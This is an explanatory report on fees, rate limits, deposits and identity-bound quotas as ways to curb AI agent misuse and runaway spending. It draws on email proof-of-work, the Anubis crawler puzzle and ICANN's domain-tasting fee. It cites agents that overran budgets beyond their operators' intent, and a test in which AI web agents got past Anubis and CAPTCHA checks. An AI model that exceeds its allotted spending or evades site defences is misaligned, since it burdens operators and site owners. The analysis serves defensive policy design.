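# Putting a cost on AI agents' actions: fees, rate limits, deposits and identity-bound quotas as safety measures

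## What it means to put a cost on an agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code, without a person approving each one. Putting a cost on those actions means making them more expensive, more limited or riskier for whoever runs the agent. Four common ways to do this are: a fee per action, a limit on the number of actions in a given period, a deposit that is forfeited for misconduct, and a quota tied to a verified person or organisation. Domain registries, stock exchanges and blockchains adopted measures like these for people and simple programs before AI agents were widely used.

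Researchers define agents in different ways. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes only systems that work with little oversight, break a broad objective into steps, change things outside the conversation through software tools, and cope with loosely specified tasks. Oversight and tools matter most when putting a cost on an agent's actions. With little oversight, an agent's pace is no longer limited by how fast a person can type, and its tools let it act on other people's systems, such as inboxes, order books and court registries.

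Handling an action often takes far more work than performing it. Citing an article in *The Guardian* on British institutions, Kommersant (2026) reported that a chatbot drafts a complaint in seconds, while staff spend much longer reading and answering it. A casework specialist at the Labour Party said that AI was involved in half of the emails it receives. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources had attributed to AI. Some letters in German social-court cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. They explain the surges with ordinary economics: people file a request when the benefit they expect exceeds the cost of filing, so a lower cost brings more requests. The collection cannot show how much of the growth AI caused, because it includes only cases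 already attributed to AI. In 87% of the cases, AI made legally fluent text easy to produce and people did the rest by hand, so most of the 84 are borderline examples of agents' actions.

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that email spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and earns spammers and their advertisers about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of harm for each $1 of revenue. Because spammers bear so little of this harm, they have no self-interested reason to send less.

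### Deterring misuse and containing runaway agents

Scalable misuse is harmful use that is profitable because each action costs little and can be repeated many times. Spam and mass fraud are the standard cases. A runaway agent keeps acting, spending or copying work beyond what its operator intended, whether or not anyone meant harm. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists malicious use and loss of control by the user as distinct risks. These risks call for different remedies, because a price deters only if a person compares it with a gain.

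A runaway agent may have no such person behind it at the time. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets. An agent that keeps retrying a failed step at a few cents a try can spend thousands of dollars before its operator notices. Because the catalogue draws on public bug reports, it shows that the fault recurs across many software frameworks but not how often it occurs. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which an accounting agent at a financial firm met a corrupted record and made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, costing about $50,000. No attacker was involved. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that another agent ran up $6,531.30 in 24 hours while scanning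 a hobby network.

All of that activity already had a price, and the operators were liable for it. The charges didn't stop any of it because nobody was monitoring them while the agent ran. Containment needs a hard cap that blocks further actions or spending once the agent reaches it, because an alert only reports the spending and someone still has to read it.

### One invented example

The four instruments are easiest to compare using a single set of numbers, all of them invented here. An agent sends 100,000 fraudulent messages a day. Each message costs its operator 0.02 cents in computation and brings in 0.2 cents on average, because one recipient in 50,000 loses $100. The operator makes a profit of $180 a day. Each message does 2 cents of harm to other people, counting victims' losses, wasted time and filtering, for a total of $2,000 a day.

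Real spam has earned much less per message. Researchers who infiltrated the Storm network of hijacked computers counted 28 sales, worth $2,731.88 in total, from almost 350 million emails, according to figures Schneier quotes in *The Economics of Spam*. Each email earned less than a thousandth of a cent, about 250 times less than in the example, which assumes that an agent's messages are more persuasive. If an agent's messages earned as little as Storm's, far smaller charges would be enough.

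### Action fees

An action fee is a non-refundable charge for each action, in money or in computation. The computational kind is proof of work, a puzzle that is slow to solve and quick to check, which *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) adapts to AI agents. A misuser stops when

expected gain per action < own cost per action + fee

The break-even fee is the fee at which the two sides are equal, which is 0.18 cents in the example. A fee of 0.2 cents turns the operator's daily profit of $180 into a loss of $20. A fee of 0.1 cents leaves a profit of $80, and if every message has the same expected return, the operator sends as many as before. Real messages differ, so a small fee would stop the operator from sending the least promising ones, but a fee below break-even mostly moves money from the fraudster to the platform.

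Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, set out this rule for email and pointed out that a flat fee sorts messages by their value to the sender, whereas the damage depends on their value to the recipient. The fee can therefore block messages that recipients would have wanted and let through harmful ones whose senders expect to earn a lot. At 0.2 cents a message, a fraudster whose better-targeted messages bring in 5 cents each carries on, while a charity must pay $200 every time it writes to 100,000 subscribers. The fee helps only if most legitimate actions are worth more to the people taking them than what they already cost plus the fee. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a scheme that sets challenges for agents on the web, applies much the same test, under which the added cost has to change the economics of large-scale abuse without overburdening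 agents on normal tasks.

The formula also assumes that the misuser pays. A contributor to CircleID (2008) noted that the Storm botnet earned less than $1 per 100,000 emails, so postage of a hundredth of a cent per email would ruin spammers while barely affecting anyone else. The contributor rejected the idea, however, because hijacked computers sent most spam and their owners would be charged.

If the agent in the example is a runaway, the 0.2-cent fee adds $200 a day to its operator's bill and changes nothing else. A prepaid balance would stop the agent when the money ran out, but only because the balance acts as a hard cap.

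### Rate limits

A rate limit is a ceiling on the number of actions in a period of time. It puts a bound on the harm:

damage ≤ actions per hour × hours until detection × harm per action

Without a limit, the example agent sends about 4,170 messages an hour. If the platform takes 48 hours to notice, the agent will have sent 200,000 messages and done $4,000 of harm. A limit of 100 messages an hour reduces the harm to $96. The formula doesn't depend on what anyone gains from the messages, so a rate limit limits the harm from a runaway agent as well as from a fraudster.

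How much protection this gives depends on how high the limit is, and commercial limits can be high. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that the published customer limits of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, range from 50 requests a minute in the first tier to 4,000 in the fourth. Even at 50 requests a minute, or 3,000 an hour, the accounting agent could have spent about $10,000 an hour at roughly $3.30 a call.

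Detection may also take longer once a limit is in place, because a burst of activity often reveals an agent. SD Times points out in *The $1.6 million weekend* that a slow retry loop can stay within every rate limit and waste money for hours. If the example agent, limited to 100 messages an hour, went undetected for 30 days, the bound would rise from $96 to $1,440. Limiting the number of actions also doesn't limit their size. Schmitz and colleagues expect rate limits to do little against submissions that grow longer instead of more numerous.

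Limits also hurt honest users. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), automatic cut-offs that halt a runaway system keep the service available but leave the task unfinished. Limits per account also work only while accounts are hard to get, so the fraudster in the example could return to full volume by using 42 accounts.

### Deposits

A deposit is money that a user locks up before acting, gets back after good conduct and forfeits after proven misconduct. On blockchains the usual word is stake. A misuser expects to lose

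chance of forfeiture × deposit

while an honest user pays

cost of tied-up capital + chance of wrongful forfeiture × deposit

Loder and colleagues proposed the attention bond, a deposit that the sender of an email puts up. The recipient sets the amount in advance and decides after reading the message whether to keep the money. This puts the risk on the sender, who knows what the message contains before the recipient does. In their model, however, a recipient who profits from seized bonds may set the deposit too high and keep out messages that would have done more good than harm.

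Suppose the platform in the example requires a deposit of 5 cents per message, holds it for 30 days, and catches one fraudulent message in ten. The fraudster would expect to lose 0.5 cents on a message that would otherwise have earned 0.18 cents, and so stops. The deposit would deter fraud even if the platform caught only one fraudulent message in 25. An honest user who sends 50 messages a day would have $75 tied up, which at 5% interest costs $3.75 a year, plus about 90 cents if the platform wrongly keeps one deposit in a thousand. Under the 0.2-cent fee, the same user would pay $36.50 a year. Deposits can therefore penalize mainly misconduct, provided that someone can prove it at reasonable expense, which the formula does not include.

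It also assumes that everyone has $75. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output by slowing its submission, rejects deposits partly because they discriminate against applicants with few resources. The charity would get back nearly all of the $5,000 it deposited for each mailing, but it would need to have the $5,000 first. Theft weakens deposits as it weakens fees, because someone who posts another person's deposit loses nothing if it is forfeited. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, warned that hijacked computers might make the whole scheme infeasible.

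A finite fund for deposits slows a runaway agent while it runs, but the threat of forfeiture does not. If each message requires a 5-cent deposit, an operator who sets aside $1,000 can have at most 20,000 messages outstanding. The agent then has to stop until some deposits are returned.

### Identity-bound quotas

One actor posing as many in order to multiply quotas, votes or rewards is carrying out a Sybil attack. The computer scientist John Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can rule such attacks out except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) sums up the result. An identity-bound quota is a rate limit attached to a verified person or organisation, so that opening more accounts does not raise it. The misuser then needs false identities,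 and

price of one extra action = price of a false identity ÷ actions it yields before the platform blocks it

Under a daily quota, blocking a false identity in half the time raises the cost per message as much as doubling the identity's price. If the quota in the example is 100 messages a day and a false identity costs $2, an identity blocked after five days has sent 500 messages at 0.4 cents each. That is more than twice the break-even figure, so the fraud loses money. If the identity survives for 20 days, the cost falls to 0.1 cents per message and the fraud is profitable again, though the operator must keep 1,000 identities active at once to send 100,000 messages a day.

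It is easy to overestimate the price of an identity, because several identities can share a resource such as a phone number. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this sharing. If the resource costs K and supports m identities, each of which costs a further c, an attacker who uses it for all m pays K/m + c per identity instead of K + c. At published phone-verification prices, estimates that ignored sharing were 1.6 to 4.3 times too high. In the example, if one $2 number could verify five identities and nothing else cost money, five days' use would reduce the cost of an extra message to 0.08 cents, and the quota would fail. Raising prices does not always help. *Identity Amortization* shows that when honest users buy one kind of verification and attackers buy another, raising the price of the first does not change the cost of an attack. A cap on identities per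 phone number can fix the sharing problem without charging people who have one account, although it inconveniences people who have good reason to keep several.

The longer an identity lasts, the less a one-off price also adds to the cost of each action. *A Review of Techniques to Mitigate Sybil Attacks* (2012) describes an economic model in which an attack succeeds only if the value of its objective, divided by the cost per identity, exceeds a critical level. Under this model, recurring fees are preferable to a single test at entry. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) formalises the requirement: keeping s identities active for T periods should cost at least sT/A times what an honest participant pays for one identity in one period, where A is the speed advantage of the attacker's fastest hardware. If upkeep in the example cost 30 cents a day, an extra message would cost at least 0.3 cents however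 long the identity survived.

An honest user who stays below the quota pays no money but has to prove who they are, and someone has to run the identity checks. A misuser can still get around the quota by hiring real people. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes making each verified person wait before submitting more. It acknowledges that a misuser could hire others to wait, but volume would then grow only with the number of people hired. For a runaway agent, the quota acts as a rate limit that opening new accounts cannot raise. In the example, an agent sending 100 messages a day for two days does $4 of harm.

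### Four questions for every case

The formulas give the expected result if people respond as assumed. Assessing what happened in an actual case means asking whether volume fell, whether the harmful share of it fell, how people evaded the measure, and who bore the burden.

A fee can reduce the total number of messages while increasing the share that are harmful. In the example, a fee of 0.1 cents doesn't stop the fraud, but it drives out every legitimate message worth less than that to its sender. In an experiment with email stamps, cited by Loder and colleagues, Robert Kraut and others found that charging made senders more selective and reduced the number of messages, but that recipients did not take postage as a sign of value.

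An assessment of evasion should state how widespread it is and what it costs the evader, since a workaround that costs more than it gains is no threat. It should also count the costs to honest users, the platform and bystanders such as the owners of hijacked machines. Governments had already added some form of friction in 14 of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Friction is the fastest response available to governments, but it deters poorer and less digitally skilled people most. If the backlog shrinks because these people stop making requests, the measure has failed.

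## Computational postage for email and its return against web crawlers

The idea of requiring computation instead of payment for each email dates from *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992). Dwork and Naor did not want ordinary postage, because they thought a note between friends should not cost as much as a stamp. They proposed a puzzle for each message that might take the sender's computer ten seconds to solve and the recipient's a hundredth of a second to check. A person writing a letter would hardly notice the delay, but a machine working around the clock could send only 8,640 messages a day.

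Email providers never widely adopted computational puzzles. But since 2025, many websites have used them against crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages automatically, often to collect training data for AI.

### How the puzzles work

In Dwork and Naor's scheme, the sender's software runs the message, the time and the recipient's address through a hash function. The result, called a hash, is a short string of bits that changes unpredictably if even one character of the input changes. The software then applies a "pricing function" to the hash and attaches the answer to the message. The recipient's software recomputes the hash, checks the answer, and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is out of date. The sender can't reuse an answer for another recipient, because a different address gives a different hash.

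The simplest of their three pricing functions requires finding a square root modulo a prime p, meaning a number y whose square leaves the same remainder as a given x when divided by p. Checking y takes one multiplication, but finding it takes at least about log p multiplications by any method they knew of, or roughly 1,000 for the 1,024-bit primes they suggested. For any pricing function, solving ten thousand puzzles must also take about ten thousand times as much computation as solving one.

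The other two functions have a secret shortcut that makes them easy to compute. A central authority would hold the shortcut and use it to stamp bulk mail, such as a call for papers, for a fee. Recipients could also keep a list of frequent correspondents whose mail needed no stamp.

Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997, needs no such authority. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a version in which the sender builds a short text, the stamp, from the recipient's address, the date and a number that the sender can vary. The sender hashes the stamp repeatedly, changing the number each time, until the hash begins with the required count of zero bits. The fastest method is trial and error. Since each bit is zero half the time, 20 zero bits take about a million tries on average, and every further bit doubles the work. The recipient verifies the stamp with a single hash, then checks the address,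 the date and a list of used stamps so that nobody can reuse one.

Back acknowledged that such a scheme favours people with fast processors. Work that took ten seconds on a 3 GHz Pentium could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, according to *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004). Dwork, Naor and Andrew Goldberg therefore designed puzzles that depend on the speed of memory, which varies much less between machines. The function in their paper *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (2003) ran only about four times slower on a 233 MHz set-top box than on a 3.06 GHz workstation.

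### How long a puzzle would have to take

Laurie and Clayton asked how hard the puzzles must be to stop spam, and whether ordinary senders could tolerate that difficulty. They started from estimates for mid-2004: 72.4 billion emails a day, 65% of them spam, and 260 million computers on the internet. That makes about 100 legitimate emails per computer per day. Mailing lists accounted for about 40% of these and would have to be exempt, because nobody could solve a separate puzzle for every subscriber. The average computer would therefore have to solve puzzles for about 60 emails a day.

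Laurie and Clayton's first calculation assumes that spammers buy their own machines. Each machine costs up to $1 a day, including its purchase price, electricity and connection, and the spammer wants to make $1 a day in profit from it. Spammers were charging advertisers about 0.005 cents per email but had once charged 0.1 cents, and they thought that puzzles might push the price back up to that level. At 0.1 cents, a spammer brings in $2 a day by sending 2,000 emails from each machine. A day has 86,400 seconds, so to limit a machine to 2,000 emails a day, each puzzle must take 86,400 ÷ 2,000 = 43.2 seconds.

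The second calculation assumes that spammers use other people's machines. Laurie and Clayton took a pool of a million hijacked computers, a plausible size when estimates of infections by a single virus, MyDoom, started at half a million. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email, or 250 million messages a day, would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so the puzzle for each message would have to take 346 seconds to solve.

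The limit of 2,000 is about 33 times the average of 60, but spammers who buy machines would choose fast ones, while everyone else would use what they already had. Even with memory-bound puzzles, this gives spammers a fourfold advantage, which reduces the margin to about eight. The limit of 250 leaves a margin of about four. Laurie and Clayton compared these margins with one weekday's logs for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider.

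| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle length | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit on a spammer's machine | 2,000 a day | 250 a day |
| Margin over average legitimate use | about 8 times | about 4 times |
| Legitimate senders blocked, counted by day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Legitimate senders blocked, counted by hour | 5% | 13% |

The hourly shares are higher because many people switch on a computer, send a batch of mail and switch it off, whereas a spammer's machine solves puzzles all night. Some of the heavy senders ran mailing lists and might have been exempt. Others were businesses that would have had to send less mail.

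A puzzle of fixed length is in effect a rate limit on each machine. The limit has to be higher than what busy legitimate senders need and lower than what a spammer needs from each machine. Laurie and Clayton had hoped that these would differ by many orders of magnitude, but legitimate use varied too much. In the logs, 93.5% of the machines sent fewer than 60 emails, but a long tail sent many times more. A spammer with a million machines needs to send few emails from each. If the pool grew to ten million, the same target would allow 25 emails per machine per day, less than half of what the average legitimate machine sent.

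Like other rate limits, a long puzzle could also contain a runaway agent. At 346 seconds a message, an agent can send at most 250 messages a day from one machine, but it can send more if it is able to rent other machines.

### Harder puzzles for suspicious senders

Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, replied that the puzzle need not be equally hard for everyone. In their scheme, new senders start with 350-second puzzles. After 14 emails without any sign of spam, the puzzles drop to 10 seconds, but if a filter later flags a message, the sender's next 14 emails require 350-second puzzles again. In their simulation, which assumed a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail, a spam email took an average of 349 seconds of computation and a legitimate one took 52. At 52 seconds per email, a legitimate machine could send about 1,660 emails a day, or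 about 28 times average use, up from 4 times.

A short formula reproduces both averages:

share of emails at the high price = m ÷ (m + (1 − p)/p)

Here m is the length of the penalty in emails and p is the chance that the filter flags an email. The share is 14 ÷ (14 + 99), or 12.4%, for a legitimate sender and almost 100% for a spammer. The scheme tolerates a filter that misses a lot of spam. With a 410-second penalty lasting ten emails, Liu and Camp found that spam still required an average of 334 seconds of computation per email when the filter caught only 30% of it. False alarms do more damage. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate mail instead of 1%, the average legitimate email would require 154 seconds, according to the formula. And if spammers wrote messages so ordinary that the filter flagged them no more often than anyone else's, both groups would have to do the same amount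 of computation per email.

John Levine objected in CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* (2006) that spammers, who hold many hijacked machines in reserve, could look up which ones had good reputations and send from those. On Liu and Camp's assumptions, this gains spammers little, since the first spam from a clean machine almost always triggers the penalty. The machine's owner suffers more, because each of the owner's own emails then takes nearly six minutes of computation. Levine expected the complaints to make the scheme fail. He also reported that Dwork had agreed with him that hijacked machines made proof of work unusable. A commenter, Matthew Elvey, answered that only a few machines would have reputations good enough to send much mail, and that their owners could afford to secure them. Levine replied that an internet provider that wanted to limit such a customer could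 use a timer instead of a puzzle.

Gardner-Stephen (2007), in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed a scheme that needs no reputation records. Senders would have to solve a puzzle only for messages that a filter suspected, and each puzzle would take about an hour. With a filter that is right 99.9% of the time, legitimate emails would take 3.6 seconds of computation on average, while a spammer's machine could send only 24 emails a day. A wrongly suspected message would arrive late, whereas an ordinary filter would block it. The paper gives the total from ten million hijacked machines as 24 million spam emails a day, but at 24 messages each the correct figure is 240 million. That is still close to the 250 million that Laurie and Clayton had set as their target.

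These schemes work fully only if most of the internet takes part. *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007) suggests that low adoption is one reason proof of work had not been effective in practice. Early adopters benefit little, since a recipient who requires proof of work before most senders can produce it loses wanted mail. Microsoft's Penny Black project accepted any form of work from senders, but a central server had to issue and check a ticket for each email. Liu pointed out that this could show Microsoft who was writing to whom, including within competing companies.

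### What a spam email earns

Laurie and Clayton had to guess what spam was worth to the people who paid for it, but researchers who infiltrated the Storm botnet in 2008 were able to measure it. They redirected some of Storm's pharmacy advertisements to fake shops, and the attempted purchases that CircleID reported work out to 0.0008 cents per email. If a machine costs $1 a day, as Laurie and Clayton assumed, a second of its time costs about 0.0012 cents. A 0.7-second puzzle would therefore have cost more than the average Storm email brought in.

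Yet Laurie and Clayton's second calculation produced a puzzle time of 346 seconds, because spammers using hijacked machines do not pay for the computing time. The Storm botnet's operators cared only about how many messages the machines could send, and a 0.7-second puzzle would still have allowed each machine more than 120,000 a day.

A commenter on the same CircleID article calculated the campaign's cost for someone who hired a botnet at the reported price of $80 per million emails. Ten billion emails would have cost $800,000 and brought in $77,000. The commenter doubted the $80 figure, but if it was right, pharmacy spam was profitable only for people who controlled their own botnet. Twenty-eight purchases from one campaign are also weak evidence for any general estimate.

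AI can now write a different message for each recipient. If such messages persuade more people, senders earn more per message on average, which raises the break-even fee.

Storm's response rate was one in 12.5 million. Laurie and Clayton put the usual rate for spam in 2004 at about 0.003%, and the rate for promotions that people had signed up for at 0.7% to 1.6%. If each response earns $100 and the messages cost almost nothing to write, the break-even fee at 0.003% is 0.3 cents, or about 260 seconds of computation at 2004 prices. If personalised fraud matched the lowest promotional rate, 0.7%, the fee would be 70 cents, or almost 17 hours. These response rates come from marketing that people wrote, and AI-written fraud may do better or worse. But the fee has to rise in proportion to the response rate, and few honest senders would pay 70 cents an email. Postage is therefore much better suited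 to stopping mass mailings that almost everyone ignores than fraud aimed at individuals.

### Deposits, and what email adopted instead

Deposits work better against profitable messages, because honest senders get their money back. A one-cent attention bond, of the kind Loder and colleagues proposed, would have made Storm's pharmacy spam unprofitable even if only one recipient in a thousand had claimed it. A $2 bond makes a message worth 70 cents to a fraudster unprofitable if more than 35% of recipients claim it. Both calculations assume that spammers put up their own money.

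Deposits are easier to organise for a small number of known bulk mailers. Laurie and Clayton thought IronPort's Bonded Sender programme might help with one-way mailing lists, such as a cinema's weekly listings, because subscribers might not realise they had to exempt the sender from the puzzle.

In practice, email came to rely on filters. Laurie and Clayton cited tests from 2003 in which the best commercial products reduced spam to 6% of the volume of legitimate mail. Liu and Camp described a market in which companies such as Brightmail and CipherTrust sold filtering by subscription, and scoring each message had replaced blacklists of known spammers. A filter protects whoever installs it, even if nobody else does, and senders whose mail it accepts don't have to do or pay anything. Sender authentication, which verifies the domain a message came from, made it possible to give each domain a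 reputation. Elvey wondered whether puzzles would add anything to authentication and reputation. Large mailbox providers have since made authentication a condition for accepting bulk mail.

Hashcash remained in use in a smaller role. Debian's manual page for the program lists its main use as helping people avoid losing email to filters and blacklists. A stamp made an email more likely to get through, but email without one could still be delivered.

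### Puzzles against AI crawlers

Crawlers have the same cost advantage as spammers. Requesting a page costs the crawler's operator very little, while the site pays for the computing and bandwidth. *Clear Human Web* (2026) puts automated traffic at more than 53% of all web traffic in 2025, and some AI crawlers fetch hundreds of thousands of pages for each visitor they send back. The automated share can be much higher on small sites. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) examined the logs of the Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, which publishes regional water-quality data. An estimated 80–95% of its traffic over 20 days came from AI bots and crawlers. The institute was happy to share its data, but the volume of requests slowed the site for human visitors.

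Anubis is free software that puts a Hashcash-like puzzle in front of a website. The visitor's browser has to find a number that, when added to text from the server, gives a hash beginning with enough zeros. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* explains that the most common AI scrapers fail because they cannot run JavaScript, the language of the programs that web pages send to browsers. Anubis lets through any scraper that solves the puzzle, on the grounds that it is "functionally a browser". Much of the protection therefore comes from checking whether the visitor can run a program at all, and the amount of computation required matters less.

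A controlled test supports this reading. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve automated tools in January and February 2026 on websites set up with different defences. Anubis blocked all three simple scrapers, which do not run JavaScript, but none of the three browser-automation programs or six AI web agents. Even the scrapers may have been blocked partly because their requests included their names, which Anubis checks before setting a puzzle.

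Fayolle and colleagues also tried Anubis together with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, although bot operators can pay people to solve such tests. The tools that got past this combination were the same ones that solved the CAPTCHA alone: OpenClaw, ChatGPT Agent, and Claude for Chrome with one of its two models. Adding the Anubis puzzle therefore blocked no more of the tools that use a browser. The experiment tested only whether a tool could get in, so it does not show whether the computation that puzzles require makes a crawler fetch fewer pages.

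Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, calculated that cost. With default settings, a puzzle takes about 65,000 hashes, and a solution admits the visitor for a week. A free-tier virtual machine could compute about two million hashes a second, enough for roughly 32 solutions. Ormandy estimated the number of websites using the project from its 11,508 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code. On that estimate, one such machine could gain a week's access to all of them in about six minutes. The estimate is rough, but the conclusion would hold even if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

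The puzzle takes a thirtieth of a second, about 1/1,400 of the time that Laurie and Clayton thought necessary against spammers who bought their own machines. A Hashcash stamp covers one email, as postage does, whereas an Anubis solution covers a week of requests, so a crawler that fetches ten thousand pages from a site does almost no computation for each. Ormandy also found that Anubis would accept the same solution again the next day, which Hashcash prevents by keeping a list of used stamps. The Anubis maintainer fixed the fault within minutes of the report.

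According to the encyclopedia article *Anubis (software)*, Codeberg, a host for open-source projects, reported in August 2025 that many AI scrapers had learned to solve Anubis's challenges. Scrappey's *what is anubis firewall* says Codeberg still considered Anubis useful because it had blocked most scraping for several months. Scrappey sells scraping services and has an interest in how such defences look, but its account fits the rest of the evidence. Anubis worked while crawler operators weren't running JavaScript, which they could start doing at little cost.

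A site can require more zeros, but each additional hexadecimal zero multiplies the work by 16 for people as well as for crawlers. *NGCaptcha* (2025) instead combines a one-to-two-second puzzle with an image test. It argues that the computation would burden a large campaign even if a botnet solved each puzzle in half a second. But at that speed, one machine could solve 172,800 puzzles a day, so the image test would have to provide most of the protection.

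The puzzle burdens people with slow devices most. A crawler can solve it with fast, specialised code, while a visitor has to run it in JavaScript, which can be slow and drain the battery on an old phone. Ormandy, who was not using a desktop browser, had to write a program to solve the puzzle before he could open the Linux kernel's mailing-list archive, and he found the project's forums full of complaints from people with limited devices. Visitors who switch off JavaScript cannot get in, which is partly why the Linux news site LWN decided against Techaro's *Anubis*. Installing Anubis will also probably keep a site out of some search engines, according to its documentation.

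## The fee on deleted domain names, 2008 to 2009

A small fee nearly ended domain tasting within a year, although uniform postage never became workable for email. Domain tasters used automated systems to register internet addresses in bulk, watched for up to five days to see whether anyone visited them, and returned the unpopular ones for a full refund.

A registry runs all the names with a particular ending, such as .com, and registrars sell them to the public. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, accredits registrars and sets rules for generic endings such as .com and .org. Most registries for these endings gave registrars a five-day grace period to delete a new name for a refund, originally so that customers could correct mistakes. Tasters used software to register names, put advertisements on them, keep those likely to earn more than the annual registration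 fee, and delete the rest.

*Understanding domain registration abuses* (Coull, White and colleagues, 2012) examined 62.6 million .com registrations from March to October 2008 and found that 76% were deleted within five days. One registrant generated names by adding stock phrases to the names of cities and diseases, registered them in batches of tens of thousands, and dropped them five days later.

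Tasting kept millions of names away from people who wanted to use them. According to submissions summarised in *GNSO Draft Final Report on Domain Tasting* (Nordling and Gasster, 2008), many of the names were misspelled trademarks, and the trademark owners' legal remedies were too slow for a name that lasted five days. Registries had little reason to object. In *Reforming the DisGrace Period*, Seltzer (2008) pointed out that a returned name cost a registry almost nothing, while each name a taster kept brought in several dollars a year.

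### The two measures

ICANN introduced two charges with the same free allowance. Each month, a registrar could delete up to 50 names or 10% of its net new registrations, whichever was greater, for free. From July 2008, each deletion above the allowance cost $0.20, the fee ICANN normally collected on a registration. Under a permanent policy that most registries adopted on 1 April 2009, the registrar also lost the registry's refund of $6.75 or more on each of these deletions.

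ICANN's *The End of Domain Tasting* gives the example of a registrar that registers 1,000 names in a month and deletes 300 during the grace period. It has 700 net new registrations, so it can delete 70 names for free and must pay for the other 230. That costs $46 at the first rate and $1,552.50 at the second.

| | June 2008 | July 2008 | April 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN's charge per excess deletion | none | $0.20 | $6.75 or more |
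| Cost to the example registrar | $0 | $46 | $1,552.50 |
| Deletions, all reporting endings | 17,668,750 | 2,785,605 | 58,218 |
| Deletions, .com only | 15,738,292 | 2,483,953 | 37,519 |

Total deletions fell by 84% in the first month and by 99.7% over the whole period. Coull and colleagues' separate counts for .com support the first figure. They work out to about 366,000 tasted names a day before July 2008 and 51,000 a day afterwards, a fall of 86%. ICANN (2010) reported that the results had lasted and that its policy council saw no need for further rules.

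### Why 20 cents was enough

Tasters made very little per name. Bret, a contributor to an ICANN mailing list, explained that they were looking for names with enough traffic to justify a registration costing about $6.50. If a taster kept one name in 100, the 99 deletions at 20 cents each would add $19.80 to the cost of finding it, about three times the cost of registering it. The fee made tasting unprofitable because tasters had to pay it on every name they deleted.

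An even smaller charge had already worked for .org. In June 2007, its registry began charging registrars five cents per deletion if they deleted more than 90% of their new names. Nordling and Gasster report that deletions fell from 2.4 million in May to 152,700 in June. Most of the tasting had come from two entities, and both stopped. But they could still taste .com names for free, so the drop shows only that tasting a .org name was worth less than five cents more to them than tasting a .com name. Tasting a .org name may itself have been worth more than five cents.

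Some tasting survived the 20-cent charge. Domain Name Wire reported that 2.6 million of July's 2.8 million deletions were subject to it, for which registrars would have owed about $520,000. Some tasters may have been slow to adjust, while others may have found names worth the money. The second charge removed the reason for tasting, since returning a name now cost about as much as keeping it for a year. The 20-cent charge had already removed most of the tasting, but deletions fell to 58,218 under a charge more than 30 times as large.

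Central billing also mattered. Each registry records every registration and deletion under its domain ending and bills an accredited registrar for them. Spammers could solve email puzzles on other people's hijacked computers, but tasters had no similar way to make someone else pay the fee. Coull and colleagues concluded that only a system-wide rule was likely to work, because abusers can easily adjust when a single registrar changes its policy. ICANN's rule covered all the generic endings that offered a grace period, but not country-code endings such as .de. ICANN's counts also exclude country-code endings, so we can't tell from them whether any tasting moved there.

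The free allowance kept the grace period useful. Most of the people consulted before the policy had wanted to abolish the period, while others argued that customers needed it to correct errors and registrars needed it to deal with fraud. Under the allowance, even a large registrar could return for free about one in eleven of the names it registered. A registrar with a million net new registrations a month could therefore taste 100,000 names without paying. But all registrars together deleted fewer than 60,000 names in April 2009, including ordinary corrections, so they can't have exploited the allowance much.

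Tasters might also have multiplied their free allowances by setting up more registrars. Accreditation involves fees and checks on finances and technical ability, as Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues note in *INFERMAL* (2025), an ICANN-funded study of phishing domains, but some companies have still collected hundreds of accreditations. Rose and Aaron (2026), in *Submission of Interisle research report*, count 501 held by one corporate family and 582 by another. The design of the allowance gave stronger protection, because splitting a business into several registrars leaves 10% of its total sales unchanged, and each extra registrar adds at most 50 free deletions a month. A family with 582 accreditations could therefore delete 29,100 names a month for free, but matching the volume of June 2008 would take more than 350,000 accreditations.

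### What else was changing

Domain tasting had already declined before ICANN's 20-cent charge took effect. A group representing trademark owners calculated that charging $0.20 for every deletion in July 2007 would have raised over $12.5 million, according to TheDomains' *Domain Tasting Report Issued Public Comment Period Now Opened* (2008). That implies about 62 million deletions that month. By June 2008 the monthly number had fallen by more than 70%, to below 18 million.

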